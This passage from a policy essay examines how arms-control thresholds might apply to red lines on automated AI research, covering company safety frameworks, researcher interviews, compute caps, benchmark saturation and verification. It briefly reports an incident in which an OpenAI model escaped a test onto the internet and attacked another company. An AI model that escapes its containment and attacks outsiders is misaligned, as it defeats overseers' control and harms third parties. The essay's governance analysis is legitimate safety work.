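Anthropic weakened the consequence of crossing the line as it made the definition more exact. The first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this "binary trigger" in February 2026, partly because it saw little point in stopping alone while competitors continued. Crossing the line now commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical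 development work and publishing reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. The company recommends stricter protections for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone. It promises to delay its own work for safety if it has a clear lead over competitors.

The part of the policy closest to Hendrycks's example is a disclosure requirement. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", the same activity that Hendrycks would answer with sabotage.

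OpenAI first revised its framework in April 2025 and stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new version has two levels, "High" and "Critical". For AI self-improvement, a model is at "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" is full automation of AI research, with the two signs in the table, and the faster pace must last several months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a "High" model, and requires safeguards even during development for a "Critical" one. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

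AI would reach Google DeepMind's revised automation threshold earlier, because replacing one team at similar cost is easier than automating all AI research cheaply. But the company also replaced the threefold figure with "substantially" faster progress, which leaves more room for argument.

No one outside the company decides whether a model has crossed these thresholds. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, objects that when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, outside groups tested its biological and hacking abilities but not self-improvement. The essay also raises the question of what would distinguish a "superhuman" research scientist from models that already beat people at narrower tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, each with an agreed scope, which may address part of the objection.

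When a company decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, outsiders may dispute the decision. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI had rated its newest model "High" for cybersecurity. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not "Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Someone else in the article suggested that the threshold might require a more serious kind of software flaw. OpenAI later announced that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a newer model. The IAEA uses nearly the same test for a significant quantity, the amount of nuclear material with which a bomb "cannot be excluded". The standard is cautious, but OpenAI still decides whether its own uncertainty is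 large enough to meet it.

Each company can rewrite its own line, so the nearest precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime since 2020, when the United States reinterpreted the rules on drones without its partners' agreement. But the companies publish their changes, so outsiders can compare the versions.

### Researchers' doubts about red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about such lines for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers defined a red line much like a trigger, except that developers as well as governments could make the big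 response.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines would help. Even supporters saw problems, mainly what Field and colleagues call the specification problem: the more precise a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger it should capture. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

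Anthropic's policy uses a doubled rate of progress as a threshold, which is fairly concrete. Because more chips or more staff could also cause a doubling, the company added the condition that automation must plausibly explain it. This condition ties the threshold more closely to the danger, but it also brings back a judgement on which reasonable people may differ.

Participants also doubted that anyone could verify or enforce a red line without heavy surveillance. They worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and that one drawn too late would be useless. One former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is at least easy to inspect.

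Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. The most common suggestions were requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research and telling outsiders more about the models companies use internally. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could do AI research, half expected companies to keep them to themselves and a fifth expected public release.

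The study is better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and people who agree to an interview on this subject probably take it more seriously than their colleagues. One author developed the themes alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for its charts. The interviews also defined automation broadly enough to include AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models. Some participants may have rejected a red line for such systems but would still accept one for fully automated research.

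### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which would have to agree on a line, have begun to talk about AI but have not publicly proposed one. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

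The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to a Voice of America report that month, no written statement from the talks included this.

Taken literally, "always under human control" might forbid fully automated research, but a government could also say that it controls any project it can switch off. The phrase has no proxy, value or counting rule. The September channel may be more useful at first, because it could let each government ask about a suspicious project before deciding that the other has crossed a line. The 1974 test treaty allowed similar consultations, but they did not settle the argument over Soviet yields until both sides agreed to measurements at the test sites.

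## Which lessons carry over to automated AI research

Six practices recur in the history of arms-control thresholds, and governments could try each of them on automated AI research. Most relied on something physical that inspectors could weigh, count or record from a distance. Some would still work on research done in software, but others would need substantial changes.

### Computation in place of plutonium

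The IAEA can rely on counting plutonium and enriched uranium because even the most skilled designers need one or the other to build a nuclear bomb.

Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI. Leading developers train their models on thousands of specialised chips, and research progress seems to depend on them too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that newer model designs save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If both are right, a cap on computing power would also slow the search for ways around the cap.

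But developers keep learning to get the same results from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a cap of C operations permits, after t years, what would once have taken C × gᵗ. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a rate of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5 times a year. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. After five years, that cap would permit the equivalent of

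10²⁴ × e^(5 × 0.92) ≈ 10²⁴ × 100 = 10²⁶ operations.

A developer who obeyed the treaty could then build a model that would take 10²⁶ operations today, the level at which California's law begins to apply.

Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of about twentyfold a year for how fast developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing model.

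| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 32 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 100 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 100,000 |
| MIRI | 20 | 3.2 million |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 | about 310 million |

The higher rates are hard to believe over five years. Ho notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make it a million times more efficient, although the designs do not look that different. Much of the gain may come from better training data, including data produced by larger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the computation. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could build larger models to learn from, so progress would probably be closer to the low estimates. But even a hundredfold gain in five years is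 a lot compared with nuclear safeguards, where the IAEA still uses its figures from the 1970s.

Efficiency also affects how many models a developer can run. At Tadepalli's rate, chips that can run ten automated researchers today could run about a thousand in five years, and those researchers might speed up progress further. Tadepalli simulated AI research with a fixed supply of chips and human staff, and progress kept accelerating by itself in 49 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability, and the simulations leave out the computation that experiments need. But automated research could plausibly make a cap outdated faster than the historical rates suggest.

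Computation is worth measuring, but a fixed cap on it would not stay effective. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of hardware, or a large amount from the start.

### A clause about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists of chemicals with a ban based on purpose, so a new nerve agent is illegal even before anyone adds it to a list. A rule on AI research would need something similar, because developers will invent methods that are on no list. But the chemical ban works because using a chemical to gas people is easy to distinguish from using it to dye cloth. Purposes are harder to separate in AI, because a company that makes its models better at programming is improving a product and moving closer to automated research at the same time.

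Stated aims are a poor guide too. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the major American AI companies all say they want to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, while China's leading companies speak of national goals. A ban on research "aimed at superintelligence" would cover companies that announce that aim but miss a rival that described the same work differently.

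A treaty clause based on whether people or AI do the research would be easier to apply than one based on the research's purpose. Tadepalli describes a catalogue in which Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had taken it over. Governments could use such a catalogue as the treaty's list of tasks and add a general ban on setting up research so that no person decides what to try next. However, Anthropic has published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot check the rating for any single task.

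The convention's condition about types and quantities is easier to adapt. Suppose a company says that a data centre serves its customers, but their requests use only 30 percent of its computing power. If the company cannot account for the rest, the amount of computing power does not fit the stated purpose, just as 300 kg of nerve agent does not fit a state's claim that it is testing gas masks. The mismatch would not prove that the company was running automated research, but it would justify an inspection. A purpose clause for AI would probably be most useful for deciding when to inspect.

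### Revising the line in time

Changing the chemical schedules took 20 months, and the United States took 15 months to apply a new limit on computer exports. AI tests now become outdated faster than that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. It released an expanded set of tasks in January 2026. By the next month, leading models could do so many of them that METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described the set as "nearly saturated". METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an upper bound of 60. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

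The problem extends beyond one organisation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found that nearly half no longer reliably separated the best models from one another. Older tests were more likely to have lost this ability. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, but tests compiled by experts kept separating the best models for longer.

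Replacing a test is slow and expensive. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimated that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR had already helped build one set of longer tasks, but models seemed to have partly saturated it during its development, according to a METR comment quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*.

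By METR's measure, which Tadepalli also uses, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would double about 4.6 times, a 25-fold increase, in the 20 months that states took to list the Novichoks. If governments set a threshold at ten-hour tasks and took that long to revise it, models could be completing 250-hour tasks by the time the change took effect.

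A single company can revise its rules faster than a group of governments can. Anthropic put five versions of its safety policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, but it needed nobody else's agreement. Governments will hesitate to let a small body rewrite their obligations every few weeks.

Governments kept raising the limits on computer exports, which pleased manufacturers, but a limit on training computation would also have to be lowered over time to keep the same abilities out of reach. At Tadepalli's rate, MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ would have to drop to 10²² in five years, and each cut would be unpopular because it would ban work that had been legal. Negotiators could write a yearly reduction into the treaty and require a vote to stop it.

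They would also have to decide when to relax the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found that none set specific criteria for ending its limits altogether. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to build a leading data centre. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

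Settling the revision procedure in advance is the most important of the six practices for AI, but the existing procedures are too slow to copy.

### Error margins and judges

Washington and Moscow argued for years over Soviet nuclear tests, partly because they had not agreed how much measurement error to allow. Measuring the pace of AI research involves similar uncertainty. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times would not be surprising. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

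Suppose a treaty set its threshold at double that earlier rate. (Anthropic's policy also refers to a doubling, but from a different baseline.) METR's best estimate would fall exactly on the threshold. If the treaty counted only the share of the speed-up due to AI, the pace would be about 1.8 times the old one, just below the threshold. Governments could agree in advance to open an inquiry when the top of the estimated range passes the threshold, and to find a breach only when the bottom does too. METR's figures would lead to an inquiry but not a finding of breach.

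AI research, unlike nuclear testing, has nothing to calibrate measurements against. Seismologists eventually checked their formulas against explosions of known size, but no AI project has a known degree of automation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives another example from the INF Treaty. Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and trained experts could check the reading. AI has no comparable instrument. Any margin would therefore have to be negotiated, though even an arbitrary one would be better than arguing about it during a crisis.

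The question of who judges is easier to settle. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, largely by asking 16 of its own researchers, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) later reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the company had framed the questions.

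The UN panel that assessed Iraq's missiles is a better model. Its experts came from governments that disagreed about the war, but they had a narrow question to answer. Finke warns that governments may reject an expert council's findings on the overall danger from AI, because they weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently. Governments would have less room to disagree about whether people had chosen a particular company's experiments in the past month.

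### An alarm before a trigger

A figure chosen for planning inspections can later be used to argue for an attack, as the significant quantity was in 2025. A threshold for opening an inquiry can be sensitive, because a false alarm leads to little more than an inspection or an awkward conversation, but a threshold for launching an attack has to be much less prone to false alarms.

In a scenario from AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, wrongly conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, and order sabotage. China is preparing a national cloud-computing service. If Washington treated the stockpile as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, it would first ask Beijing about it.

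This separation needs time between the two events. AI Frontiers warns that a breakthrough could come within days or even hours, and that each side might strike first, expecting the other to do so. Slower progress would leave more time, but the alarm would still have to come early. If a measure doubles every 131 days and an inquiry takes three months, the alarm must sound at about 60 percent of the trigger value. If the measure grows twice as fast, the figure falls to about 40 percent. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its usual tests on a single model, not counting any negotiation over access.

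Governments can also sound an alarm instead of acting. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, a board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Governments that agreed only on alarms would be just as free to do nothing. Still, the case for two separate thresholds is strong as long as progress takes months, though much weaker if a breakthrough could take days.

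### Work just under the line

Navies built cruisers of just under 10,000 tons, and Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips to stay within an export rule. Finke expects AI companies to behave similarly, putting substantial effort into meeting the letter of a treaty's conditions, whatever the intent behind them. They could stop a training run just short of the limit, divide work among many small clusters, or keep one employee to approve experiments that an AI had designed.

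There is little direct evidence so far that AI companies limit training runs to stay below regulatory thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are below the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold, but within a factor of three of it. Cost could explain them just as well. Companies also have less reason to avoid a threshold that triggers duties than one that triggers a ban.

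AI developers have less control over their products than shipbuilders do. They can stop a run at a chosen number of operations, but they cannot predict exactly what the model will be able to do. Developers are therefore likely to cluster just below a limit on computation, whereas they might cross a limit on ability by accident. Governments should set the computation limit low enough that they could tolerate many developers working just below it, each getting more out of the same amount of computation every year.

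### Would a simpler line hold better?

The economist Thomas Schelling challenged the use of points on a scale as limits. He argued in the 1960s that adversaries who cannot negotiate freely tend to settle on limits that mark a difference in kind, such as a river or a complete ban on poison gas. Everyone understands a complete ban the same way, whereas allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and once one side exceeds the agreed amount there is no obvious next limit.

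The record of arms control supports this only in part. A ban on all nuclear tests avoids the arguments over yield that troubled the 150-kiloton limit. But the Soviet Union probably kept to that limit, and the 300 km figure for missiles has lasted since 1987. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapon, did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building a huge arsenal. A simple limit makes it easier to agree on what counts as a violation, but other states still have to detect violations.

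Full automation seems to be the kind of limit Schelling preferred, because having no people in the research process is the end of a scale, like using no poison gas in war. But a company could approach it without any visible break. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. If people did 10 percent of the work, they would do about 4 percent after one doubling and under 1 percent after three. Three doublings would take about 13 months at the recent pace. The calculation depends on an assumption about how research work divides into long and short tasks, but a gradual decline in people's share seems more likely than a sudden one.

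A complete halt to training large AI models would be easier to observe, because training them takes so many chips. But a treaty would need a number to define "large". Schelling's argument is therefore more useful for the promises leaders make to each other than for the rules inspectors apply. Leaders could promise that people will always direct AI research, but inspectors would still need measurements to tell whether a country was keeping that promise.

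### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Some writers think that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misleading. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, when weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air. Even with this evidence, some senior officials refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and according to the essay, people might recognise it only gradually.

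Fujimoto and Benz cite three further differences between nuclear weapons and AI, drawn from the work of Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments built nuclear weapons, but private companies are building AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical plants, whereas AI is digital. And AI changes so quickly that the technology may be different by the time negotiators finish. Fujimoto and Benz still use the nuclear comparison because the stakes are similar, the history of rivals checking on each other is unusually long, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The history is the best of these reasons, and researchers' familiarity with the comparison does not show that it is accurate.

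These differences matter less for some precedents than for others. Inspectors already visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and export controls on computers had to keep up with a fast-changing commercial industry. AI also depends more on physical equipment than the second point suggests, since leading developers need large data centres full of chips from a few manufacturers. Those chips are easier to find than software, but finding them does not reveal what the software is doing.

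AI Frontiers argues that governments could monitor the wrong things. Chips, data centres and computing power are visible, but new algorithms, model designs and uses of data are harder to see and may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years. Spying could fill some of the gaps, but an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, which would give each side reason to treat monitoring as theft.

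Outsiders can see a little of what AI companies do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In spring 2025, contributors added code that would normally take very high effort on about 2 percent of working days. A year later, they did so on about 8 percent. This suggests that AI was helping them, but it does not show how much of OpenAI's research was still directed by people.

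Better evidence has to come from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up the company's work, though AI systems could not yet develop their own successors without people. METR could investigate further because Anthropic gave it access. An American company that shares its records with an American nonprofit may still refuse Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese company would have similar reasons to refuse American ones.
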